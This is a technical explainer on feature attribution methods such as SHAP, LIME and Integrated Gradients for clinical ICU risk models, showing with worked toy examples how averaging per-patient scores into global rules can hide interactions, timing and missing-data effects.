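# From per-patient explanations to general rules: what feature attributions can show about clinical time-series models

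## Explaining one prediction and describing a whole model

Clinical risk models estimate a patient's chance of a later event, such as death in hospital, sepsis or kidney injury. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) distinguish this task from diagnosis, in which software helps find a disease that is usually already present. Many recent risk models are deep neural networks that process a patient's hourly measurements, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it predicted a high risk for one patient and a low risk for another. A common way to explain such a prediction is feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to that prediction. Researchers often combine the scores from thousands of patients and present the result as what the model has learned, or even as a medical rule. Whether this is sound depends first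 on how the scores are calculated.

### One patient, one map

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman with sepsis is at the end of her second day in an intensive care unit (ICU). *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III* (2023) describes a mortality task in which a model receives 17 clinical variables from the first 48 hours of a stay and predicts death in hospital. On an hourly grid, that makes 17 rows and 48 columns, or 816 cells. Her hospital's model takes an input of the same size, and one of its rows is lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. A recurrent network would process the columns in order, updating a list of numbers called its hidden state at every hour, and a final layer would turn the last state into a probability. A transformer would process all 48 columns together, mixing them with weights it computes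 from the data. Either model would output one number, say a 38% risk of death, compared with its average of 12% over all ICU patients.

The attribution map is a second grid of the same shape as the input. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for any model $f$ and any input $x$ with $d$ entries, as a list $A$ of $d$ numbers, in which $A_i$ is the importance of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$. In this woman's map, large positive scores might lie on lactate from hour 38 onwards, smaller ones on a falling blood pressure, and a negative score on her steady level of consciousness. If the high scores lie on a lactate result from a mislabelled tube, her doctor can disregard the 38% prediction, and if they lie on a trend that the night shift missed, the doctor can look into it.

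A committee that has to approve the model for the whole hospital learns much less from the map, which doesn't show whether lactate matters for patients without sepsis, whether a high value ever lowers the output, or what the model does when nobody has ordered the test. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They warn that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", since an input that matters in one case may hardly matter overall, and vice versa.

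A single explanation can be enough to show that a model is unreliable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but an explanation of its prediction for one post showed that the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" had determined the prediction. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But one explanation cannot show that a model has no other faults, so people want to combine many explanations.

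A *local attribution* is a set of scores for one prediction. For a grid of variables and hours, these scores form an attribution map. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over a whole population of patients. People used to produce one by building a model simple enough to summarise. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) contrasts this approach with newer methods that summarise a complex model's behaviour for one prediction at a time. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many local attributions into one global explanation. The most common version averages the absolute values of each input's scores.

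A *rule* has a condition and an outcome, as in "if lactate is above 4 and rising, predicted risk is high". This rule describes the model, so anyone who can run the model can check it. If it said "risk" instead of "predicted risk", it would describe patients, and checking it would require data on patients' outcomes. The *baseline* is the reference input or population against which a method measures its scores. "Because of her lactate" means "because her lactate was 4.6 rather than something else", and the baseline provides that comparison.

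### How four methods produce scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the model had only two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. With neither value known, the expected prediction is the average, 12%. With only her lactate known it is 22%, with only her blood pressure 16%, and with both 38%. If lactate is added first, it is credited with 10 percentage points and blood pressure with the remaining 16. If blood pressure is added first, it is credited with 4 points and lactate with 22. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving lactate 16 points and blood pressure 10, which add up to the 26-point difference between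 12% and 38%. Twelve of those points arise only when both values are known. SHAP splits them evenly between the two inputs, so the final scores don't show that the inputs interacted.

For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already revealed, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given the values in that group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. The scores and the base value $E[f(z)]$ add up to the prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the distance from the mean. A patient whose lactate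 equals the mean therefore gets a lactate score of zero, however large the weight.

Exact computation is infeasible for a grid of 816 cells because the number of groups $S$ has 246 digits, so software samples some of the groups. It also has to approximate $v(S)$, because most networks cannot run with inputs left out. The usual method fills the unrevealed cells with values from other patients, which assumes that the inputs are independent of one another.

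LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of inputs switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula $g$ to the outputs, counting copies near the original more heavily. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

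where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are on, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A cap on the number of inputs with a nonzero weight keeps the formula short, and the weights are the scores. For text, switching an input off means deleting a word. For lactate at hour 40 somebody has to pick a replacement value, so a baseline enters here as well. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression of this kind returns Shapley values if it gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs switched on; they named that version Kernel SHAP. LIME's original weights came from a rule of thumb, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

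Integrated Gradients works from the inside of the network. A gradient measures how much the output moves when an input moves a little, and it fails as a score wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input that caused the whole change gets no credit. The clinical counterpart would be a risk that stops rising once lactate passes some level: the sickest patients would show no effect of lactate at all. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the patient's record $x$:

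$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, using 20 to 300 points along the line brings the sum within about 5% of this difference, which users can check by adding up the scores.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each number half because neither can raise the minimum alone. Both answers are exact under their own conventions for sharing credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat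 subjective".

Choosing a baseline is awkward in medicine because no patient corresponds to the black picture that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for images, which contains no signal and gets an output near zero. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) carries the last measurement forward over gaps, rescales each variable to a mean of zero, and fills the remaining empty cells with zeros. An all-zero baseline then represents a patient who is average for the ICU in every variable at every hour. Scores measured from this baseline describe departures from a typical intensive-care patient, so a lactate level that would alarm a family doctor may score close to zero. The starting value also differs from SHAP's, which is the average of the model's predictions, because that average generally does not equal the prediction for an average patient.

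A model with attention computes its attention weights while making a prediction. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) describes a recurrent network with attention, which assigns a weight $\alpha_t$ to the hidden state $h_t$ of each step and bases its output on the weighted sum $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. A transformer computes many such sets of weights, in several layers. Researchers treat large weights as signs of importance. For example, *Transformers for prompt-level EMA non-response prediction* (2021) plots the weights for five successive questionnaire prompts to show which ones matter for predicting whether a person will ignore the sixth.

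Attention weights take little compute to obtain, but they give less information than the other scores. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether an input raised or lowered the risk. In a recurrent model, each weight applies to an hour rather than a variable, and the state at hour 40 already contains traces of all the hours before it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an input can also reach the output through the recurrent state and the memory cell, which the weights leave out. Researchers have disputed whether attention counts as explanation since *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports both sides. A later variant, which Fan and colleagues include in their comparison, multiplies the attention weights by gradients to account for how strongly the output responds to them.

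All four methods apply to many kinds of data. *What went wrong and when?* proposes FIT, a method specifically for time series that scores an observation by how much it contributes to the change in the model's predicted distribution from one time step to the next.

### What hospital records do to the scores

Much of the data in this field comes from two public databases, MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, both from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The current release of MIMIC-IV covers 65,366 intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), so the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012.

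The complete hourly grid is largely a product of preprocessing. In *Mind the Missing*, Kwon, Yoon and Lee (2025) distinguish vital signs, which staff record often, from laboratory tests, which arrive sporadically. Even vital signs have gaps. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) found that for patients aged 65 and over in MIMIC-III, about 61% of the first 24 hours had no temperature reading. Lactate is measured even less often. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. The median patient had three lactate measurements on the first day, and 60.2% of patients had none on the second. Three measurements can fill at most three of the 24 hourly cells, and preprocessing software fills in the rest.

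Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, set out the main ways to handle missing measurements. One can fill a gap with the variable's mean or its last measured value. One can also add two inputs for every cell: a mask, which is 1 if the variable was measured and 0 if not, and the time since the last measurement. Their model, GRU-D, fills a gap with a blend of the last value and the mean, and shifts the blend towards the mean as time passes. Each choice changes what an attribution map means. If software repeats a lactate result from hour 38 until hour 47, that result's influence spreads over ten cells, each of which may look minor. With a mask in the model, lactate has several scores, one for its level and others for whether and when it was tested. Among newer designs, *Missingness as Signal* (2026) processes the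 mask in a separate stream, while *A Cost-Effective Multimodal LLM Reasoning Framework for Question Answering* (2026) drops the hourly grid and keeps the original measurement times.

The gaps carry information because staff test the patients they worry about. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists this among the biases of hospital laboratory data, since testing becomes more frequent as disease gets worse and doctors often order tests on suspicion. Shi and colleagues measured how much this information helps a model predict death in the ICU within the next 12 hours. They evaluated the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fatal case above a randomly chosen non-fatal one (0.5 is guessing). A model given only the counts of measurements and gaps, without the measured values, reached 0.76. One given the patients' characteristics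 and measured values reached 0.85, and one given all of these inputs reached 0.86. So a high score for lactate in a patient's map may reflect her blood chemistry or a doctor's decision to send the sample. Leaving the mask out does not remove the ambiguity, because a cell that holds exactly the population mean is a fairly clear sign that nobody took the measurement.

Neighbouring hours cause a different problem. Heart rate at two o'clock is a good guess for heart rate at three, and values carried forward are exact copies. Under the independence shortcut, SHAP software will combine this woman's pulse of 130 at two o'clock with someone else's pulse of 62 at three. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that mixtures unlike anything in the training data could distort the scores. Without the shortcut, however, a cell can get credit even if it has no effect on the output. Suppose a model's output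 depends on lactate at hour 40 but not at hour 41, and the two cells always hold the same value. Knowing one value reveals the other, so the exact formula gives each cell half the credit. The independence shortcut gives all the credit to hour 40, but both results are called SHAP values.

Stays also differ in length. In MIMIC-III the median ICU stay was 2.1 days, with a quarter shorter than 1.2 days and a quarter longer than 4.6. Recurrent networks can process sequences of any length, but the resulting maps have different widths, and hour 40 may come just before discharge for one patient and at the start of a long decline for another. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017) uses a fixed 48-hour window for its mortality task, while in its decompensation task the model makes a new prediction every hour until death or discharge. The decompensation task therefore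 yields dozens of overlapping maps per patient, and more for longer stays. Anyone who pools maps has to decide which hours correspond across patients and how much each patient should count.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Suppose someone pools the maps anyway and arrives at the rule about lactate above 4 and rising. People who call such a rule reliable may mean any of three things.

Researchers who call an explanation correct may mean that it faithfully reflects what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. This faithfulness concerns one trained network, and they can test it without data from new patients, for instance by deleting the high-scoring inputs and measuring how far the output falls.

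Calling a rule general may mean that it is stable, so that the same rule would come out after retraining the model or switching to another attribution method. Training starts from random values and can produce different networks. If the same lactate value fills ten hourly cells, one network may rely mostly on hour 40 and another on hour 44, with almost identical predictions. Their attribution maps can then disagree even though each is faithful to its own network. A hospital that retrains its model every year could therefore get a different explanation each year for what looks like the same behaviour.

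Or they may mean that the rule also holds for new patients and at other hospitals. Mesinovic and colleagues stress the need to test this through external validation. Pradhan and colleagues note that laboratories often measure lactate as part of a bundled blood-gas panel, but doctors can also order it separately. The presence of a lactate result is a warning sign where doctors order the test on suspicion, but means very little where every blood gas includes it. A model trained at the first kind of hospital could therefore make wrong predictions at the second, and even a rule that described the model perfectly would then be wrong about the patients there.

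A rule could pass all three tests and still not identify a cause. *Moving beyond the empty cell* describes how ICU staff check blood sugar more often in patients they believe are at risk, so frequent checks are associated with poor outcomes. A model could learn this association. The rule "if staff check blood sugar very often, predicted risk is high" could then match the model exactly, remain true after every retraining, and hold in every hospital where staff watch their sickest patients most closely, even though checking less often would not make those patients safer.

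## What is kept and lost when scores are averaged over patients

The simplest way to turn thousands of attribution maps into one statement about a model is to average them. To begin with a model that has no time axis, let $\phi_{n,i}$ be the score of input $i$ for patient $n$, with $N$ patients in all. The signed mean $m_i$ and the mean absolute value $a_i$ are

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_{n,i}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|\phi_{n,i}|.$$

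For SHAP values, the signed mean is often useless. SHAP measures each score relative to the average prediction for a baseline population. If the scores are averaged over that same population, the exact formula gives every input a signed mean of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. A signed mean is informative only for a subgroup. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026) averaged signed scores over only the radio-link failures that their model had predicted correctly, so a positive average meant that an input had pushed the model towards the right answer.

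The mean absolute value is the usual choice. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists applications in fields from geoscience to psychiatry. A typical paper ranks the inputs by $a_i$ in a bar chart and discusses those with the longest bars. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that even $a_i = 0$ does not guarantee that the model could do without an input, though readers may conclude this about the inputs at the bottom of the chart.

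Lundberg and colleagues popularised this step from local to global in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They found an algorithm that quickly computes exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees, which made it practical to score every patient in a dataset. They averaged the sizes of the scores, but they also drew plots that show individual patients because, as they explained in the preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a single number per input "conflates" the size of an effect with its prevalence.

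Suppose a finding is present in a share $p$ of patients and always shifts the prediction by the same amount $w$. Its score is $w(1-p)$ in patients who have it and $-wp$ in the rest, so its mean absolute score is $2wp(1-p)$. A rare finding that adds 40 percentage points of risk in 5% of patients has a mean absolute score of 3.8 points. So does a common finding that adds only 7.6 points in half of all patients. Their bars have the same length, although only the rare finding ever dominates a patient's prediction.

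In a summary plot, each input has a row and each patient is a dot in that row, placed according to the score and coloured according to the input's value. The rare finding would appear as a few dots far to the right. A dependence plot shows one input in more detail by plotting all the pairs $(x_{n,i}, \phi_{n,i})$, with the value on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical. For lactate, it could show the level at which the score turns positive and whether the score stops rising above that level. Lundberg and colleagues made this plot of systolic blood pressure for a mortality model and saw that high pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones.

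### Three rules behind one bar chart

The bar chart can also hide how inputs combine. For example, three models might each use two yes/no inputs, L for high lactate and V for being on a ventilator, where each is present in half the patients, independently of the other. Model A predicts a risk of 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.2V, so each finding adds 20 percentage points. Model B predicts 0.5 if both findings are present and 0.1 otherwise. Model C predicts 0.5 if exactly one is present and 0.1 otherwise.

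Model A is linear, so L's score is its weight times its distance from the mean, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 if L is present and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 if it is absent.

Model B predicts 0.5 for the quarter of patients with both L and V and 0.1 for the others, so its average prediction is 0.2. Half of the patients with L also have V, so the average prediction for patients with L is 0.3. For a patient with both findings, L adds 0.10 if revealed first (from 0.2 to 0.3) and 0.20 if revealed second (from 0.3 to 0.5), so its score is the average, +0.15. For a patient with L only, L again adds 0.10 if revealed first. If V's absence is revealed first, the prediction drops to 0.1 and L then adds nothing, so L's score is +0.05, even though 0.1 is the lowest risk that Model B can predict.

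In Model C the average prediction is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 when only L is known. L therefore gets no credit if it is revealed first. If it is revealed second, it gets credit for the full change from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives L a score of +0.10 or −0.10.

| Patient | A: prediction | A: score of L | B: prediction | B: score of L | C: prediction | C: score of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
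| L and V | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| L only | 0.3 | +0.10 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| V only | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.10 | | 0.10 | | 0.10 |

L and V are interchangeable within each model, so they have the same mean absolute value, and all three models produce the same bar chart, with two bars of length 0.10. But the models follow different rules, so a reader can't recover a model's rule from the chart. For a patient with high lactate and no ventilator, Model A predicts a risk of 30%, Model B 10% and Model C 50%.

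The signed means are all zero, so they don't distinguish the models. Restricting the signed mean to patients with L gives +0.10 for Model A, +0.10 for Model B and 0 for Model C, which separates C from the other two but not A from B. The dependence plot separates all three. Above "L present" it has one point for Model A (+0.10), two for Model B (+0.15 and +0.05) and two for Model C (+0.10 and −0.10). *Explainable AI for Trees* includes a user study with similar toy models, "sickness scores" built on a sum, an AND and an exclusive OR.

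Vertical spread in a dependence plot can have causes other than interaction. The inputs in this example are independent. If lactate and blood pressure were correlated and the software accounted for this, it would split credit between them, and two patients with the same lactate could have different lactate scores even in an additive model. Sampling error in the scores also adds spread.

### Separating interactions from individual effects

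Lundberg and colleagues also proposed SHAP interaction values, which divide an input's score into a part of its own and parts that it shares with each other input. With $v(S)$ again the expected prediction when the inputs in $S$ are known, the share of input $i$ in its interaction with $j$ is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{2\,(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr],$$

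and what remains of the score is the input's own effect, $\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}$. The bracket compares the effect of revealing $i$ when $j$ is known with its effect when $j$ is unknown. The 2 in the denominator divides the interaction equally between the two inputs.

With only two inputs, the sum has one term. For a patient with both findings, L's share of the interaction in Model B is half of 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2, which is 0.05. In Model C it is half of 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3, which is −0.10, and in Model A it is zero. The share's sign varies from patient to patient, but its size is always 0 in Model A, 0.05 in Model B and 0.10 in Model C. Subtracting the share from L's score leaves an own effect of size 0.10 in Models A and B and zero in Model C. Here, even averaging the absolute values of the two parts separately would distinguish the models.

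Applying this to an intensive-care network is harder because the 816 cells of an hourly map form 332,520 pairs for each patient. The fast exact algorithm works for trees, so a recurrent network or a transformer would require estimating the values by sampling.

Pairwise interaction values also misrepresent effects that depend on three inputs together. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk only if lactate is high at hour 39, lactate is still high at hour 40 and blood pressure is low at hour 40, and the baseline is a reference patient with none of these. Each of the three inputs gets a SHAP value of 10 points. The interaction formula assigns each input 7.5 points from each of its two pairs, which leaves −5 points as its own effect. A reader would think that high lactate on its own lowers the risk, although in this model it never does.

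### Collapsing the time axis

An intensive-care map has a score $\phi_{n,i,t}$ for every hour $t$, so a chart with one bar per variable requires a way to reduce each row to a single number. Papry and colleagues express the two usual ways in one formula:

$$\psi_{n,i} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,\phi_{n,i,t} + \alpha\,|\phi_{n,i,t}|\bigr], \qquad \psi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi_{n,i}.$$

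Setting $\alpha$ to 0 adds up the signed scores, and setting it to 1 adds up their sizes.

Opposite effects cancel in a signed sum. Suppose a woman's blood pressure falls overnight and contributes +10 points to her predicted risk, then recovers by morning and contributes −10. The signed sum for blood pressure is zero, the same as for a patient whose pressure never affected the prediction. The sum of absolute values is 20 points, the same as for a patient whose pressure stayed low and contributed +10 twice. Mixed effects occur in practice, as in the attributions of *GARLIC* (2026), a model for intensive-care time series, which include both risk-raising and stabilising patterns across variables and times. A third option is to sum the signed scores for each patient and then take the absolute value. This gives the size of the variable's net effect on each prediction, but the recovered patient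 still counts as zero.

Summing absolute scores favours variables with many measurements. Suppose staff record heart rate once an hour for 48 hours and measure lactate three times. Each heart rate reading has a score of plus or minus 0.5 points, and each lactate result has a score of 5 points. Heart rate totals 24 points and lactate 15. Dividing by the number of measurements gives 0.5 points for heart rate and 5 for lactate, which reverses the ranking.

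The total measures how much a variable moves predictions over a whole stay, while the average per measurement describes the effect of one more reading, so neither is correct in general. Dividing by the number of measurements can also remove real information, because the timing of measurements is itself informative, as the review *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes. A model that relies on how often staff check a variable would look less dependent on it after the division.

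Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, chose the average per measurement. Their transformer, developed on records of 9,496 trauma cases in the Capital Region of Denmark, predicts death within 30 days of an injury. For each variable that changes over time, they averaged absolute SHAP values over measured positions only, to make densely and sparsely recorded variables comparable.

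The results for drugs show this effect. The average patient had 13.0 prescriptions for opioids and 0.4 for haemostatics, which are drugs that stop bleeding, yet haemostatics ranked among the drug groups with the highest importance per measurement. For a drug, a measured position is a period in which the patient received it, so the average excludes periods without it. The ranking therefore shows how strongly the model responds when a patient gets a haemostatic, regardless of how rarely that happens.

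Millarch and colleagues also report that fixed characteristics such as age contributed most to the predictions. One hour after first contact, age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.171, while the Glasgow Coma Score, a bedside measure of consciousness, had 0.0484. A fair comparison would use totals for both, but only the age figure is a total for the patient; the coma score figure is an average per measured cell. Four cells with that average value would add up to 0.19, more than age.

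The trend over time in this study is similarly ambiguous. Importance per measurement fell as the stay went on, while the importance of fixed characteristics rose. An average per cell would fall even if the total stayed constant, because the number of cells grows. Later cells also cover longer periods, and later time points include only the patients still under care. To limit computation, Millarch and colleagues computed explanations for at most 500 patients at a time, and a random 500 from their test set would include only about 18 deaths.

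Another approach is to group cells before scoring them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) uses methods based on TimeSHAP, which can treat a whole time step as one player in the Shapley game. It also adds a mask for stays of different lengths. A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. In the three-part alarm example, the two lactate cells total 20 points and blood pressure has 10. If each variable is a single player, lactate and blood pressure get 15 points each, because the alarm needs both. Adding up cell scores can therefore give a variable a larger total just because it occupies more cells, even when every SHAP value is exact.

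Converting scores for groups of hours back into hourly scores also requires care. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) examines scores for whole segments of a series. If a six-hour segment has a score of 12 points and software copies that score to each hour, the hours add up to 72. Dividing the score equally preserves the total, at 2 points per hour, but makes the six hours look equally important, which nobody has tested.

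### Which hours belong together

Keeping the time axis and averaging column by column avoids these choices, but the same hour can fall at different stages of illness for different patients. An average score for lactate at hour 12 may mix patients recovering from planned surgery with patients about to go into septic shock.

Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, distinguish left alignment, where researchers line up patients by an event such as admission, from right alignment, where they count back from the outcome. Most of the sepsis models in their survey used right alignment. Counting back puts patients at more similar stages of the disease, but patients who never develop sepsis have no onset to count back from. Some researchers assign them a random onset time, and others use the last recorded time of the admission. If they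 use the last recorded time, the average for "three hours before onset" compares patients on the verge of sepsis with patients about to go home.

Lauritsen and colleagues applied four such framings to the same hospital data and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP separately for each. The inputs themselves differed, with heart rate missing from 36.6% of the samples when they counted back a fixed time from onset and from none when predictions were made on clinical demand. Counting back from onset gave the best discrimination, with an AUC of 0.906, but nobody at the bedside knows when onset will be. A rule read off a right-aligned average has the same problem, because a doctor can't check whether a patient is three hours away from sepsis.

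*Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) uses right alignment for its explanations. It reports the mean absolute SHAP values of five leading features in six one-hour bins before the documented recognition of a stroke, and the values go up and down instead of rising steadily. The time of recognition depends on when staff noticed the stroke, so even with right alignment, one bin can contain patients at different stages of the event.

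In the summary plots of the same study, each dot is a time window, so a patient with many windows appears many times. With hourly predictions, a plain average over maps would give a stay of 4.6 days almost four times the weight of a stay of 1.2 days. Averaging within each patient first would give every patient equal weight.

It is also unclear how to combine one patient's maps when a model makes repeated predictions. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a network that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 variables. A week has 2,016 time steps, so one patient has 2,016 maps, each with 465,696 cells. They compared maps from adjacent time steps for two patients and found large differences, although little should change in five minutes. They saw no clear reason to prefer a plain average,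 a rolling window or some other way of combining the maps. Two patients are too few to show how common the problem is, and both were already in circulatory failure at the chosen moments, a state that the prediction task excludes. But when adjacent maps differ this much, their average may look smooth and match neither.

Gradient and SHAP-based methods in that study also gave most of the credit to the current time step and almost none to earlier hours. Averaging such maps would make the model appear to ignore the patient's history. Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, found that how credit is spread over time can depend on how the software fills in unrevealed cells. They explained a survival model trained on data from 312 patients with a chronic liver disease. When they filled the cells without accounting for correlations over time, all the credit went to the last time step. When they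 used values predicted from the preceding time step, earlier measurements received more. The second method assumes that values depend linearly on the previous ones, which Anokhina and colleagues warn could create spurious correlations, so neither result settles how much the model uses the past.

### Grouping patients before averaging

Averaging scores over two kinds of patient can produce a profile that fits neither. Suppose lactate adds 20 points of risk in half of the high-risk patients, and a low level of consciousness adds 20 points in the other half. The average is then 10 points for each. Grouping patients with similar scores and averaging within each group keeps the two profiles separate.

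To group patients by their scores, researchers treat each patient's scores as a list of numbers, calculate the distance between every two lists, and use a clustering algorithm to find groups of patients whose lists are close together. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering because the scores come from a model trained to predict an outcome. Unlike raw measurements, SHAP values are all in the units of the prediction, so researchers don't have to decide how large a difference in blood pressure should count as much as one unit of lactate. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) describes the resulting groups as different pathways to similar predictions.

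The method can work when such pathways exist. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) tested it on simulated data in which one class contained two known subgroups. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions, recovered both subgroups from a neural network's SHAP values, and the same grouping fitted the SHAP values of the two other classifiers. However, the neural network's SHAP values formed the cleanest clusters, and hospital data would have no known subgroups to check the choice of classifier against.

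Clustering also assumes that patients with similar scores have similar reasons for their predictions, which can be false. In Model C, a patient with high lactate and no ventilator has scores of +0.10 for L and +0.10 for V, and so does a patient on a ventilator with normal lactate. Any algorithm that uses only the scores will group these patients together, although their findings are opposite. Listing the input values next to each group's average scores would show that the group is mixed. In Models A and B, the four kinds of patient all have different scores, so clustering can separate them.

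HDBSCAN can also leave patients unassigned if they are not in a dense region, so the group profiles may not cover the whole population. Patients with unusual combinations of illnesses are the most likely to be left out. Other algorithms assign every patient to a group, but may place these patients with others they hardly resemble.

The choice of distance measure also matters when clustering whole attribution maps. Suppose lactate adds 20 points at hour 20 in one patient and 20 points at hour 26 in another, and all their other scores are zero. The straight-line distance between their maps is about 28 points, but each is 20 points from a patient whose scores are all zero, so both are closer to that patient than to each other. Adding up the signed scores over time before clustering makes the two lactate patients identical, but it also groups the woman whose blood pressure fell and recovered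 with the patients whose blood pressure never mattered, because her positive and negative scores cancel.

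## What has been proved about local and aggregated scores

Made-up models such as A, B and C can show that a summary sometimes misleads. A proof can cover a whole class of methods and states the conditions under which they fail. Most proofs in this field show only that a method can fail for some model, but a few apply under conditions that are common in hospital data.

### The same score for opposite responses

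Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores cannot, in general, show how a model's prediction would change if an input changed slightly. A doctor who sees a large positive score for lactate therefore cannot assume that the predicted risk would fall if the lactate came down a little.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. A linear method scores each part of a sum separately, so if a model adds up one function of lactate, another of blood pressure and so on, lactate's score depends only on the lactate function. LIME in its original form is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

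For an additive model, these two properties determine the lactate score:

$$\phi_{\text{lactate}} = g(x) - E[g(X)],$$

where $g$ is the lactate function, $x$ is the patient's lactate and $X$ ranges over the baseline. The formula contains the height of the function at her lactate level and its average height, but not its slope. Consider two possible lactate functions, each running in straight lines between five levels:

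| Lactate level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function, points of risk | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second function, points of risk | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If the five levels are equally common, both functions average 12 points. A patient with a lactate of 4 has a SHAP value of 20 − 12 = +8 points under either one. But if her lactate drops to 3, the first model's prediction falls by 10 points and the second model's rises by 10. Integrated Gradients also gives the same score for both, 20 points, when the reference patient has a lactate of 1.

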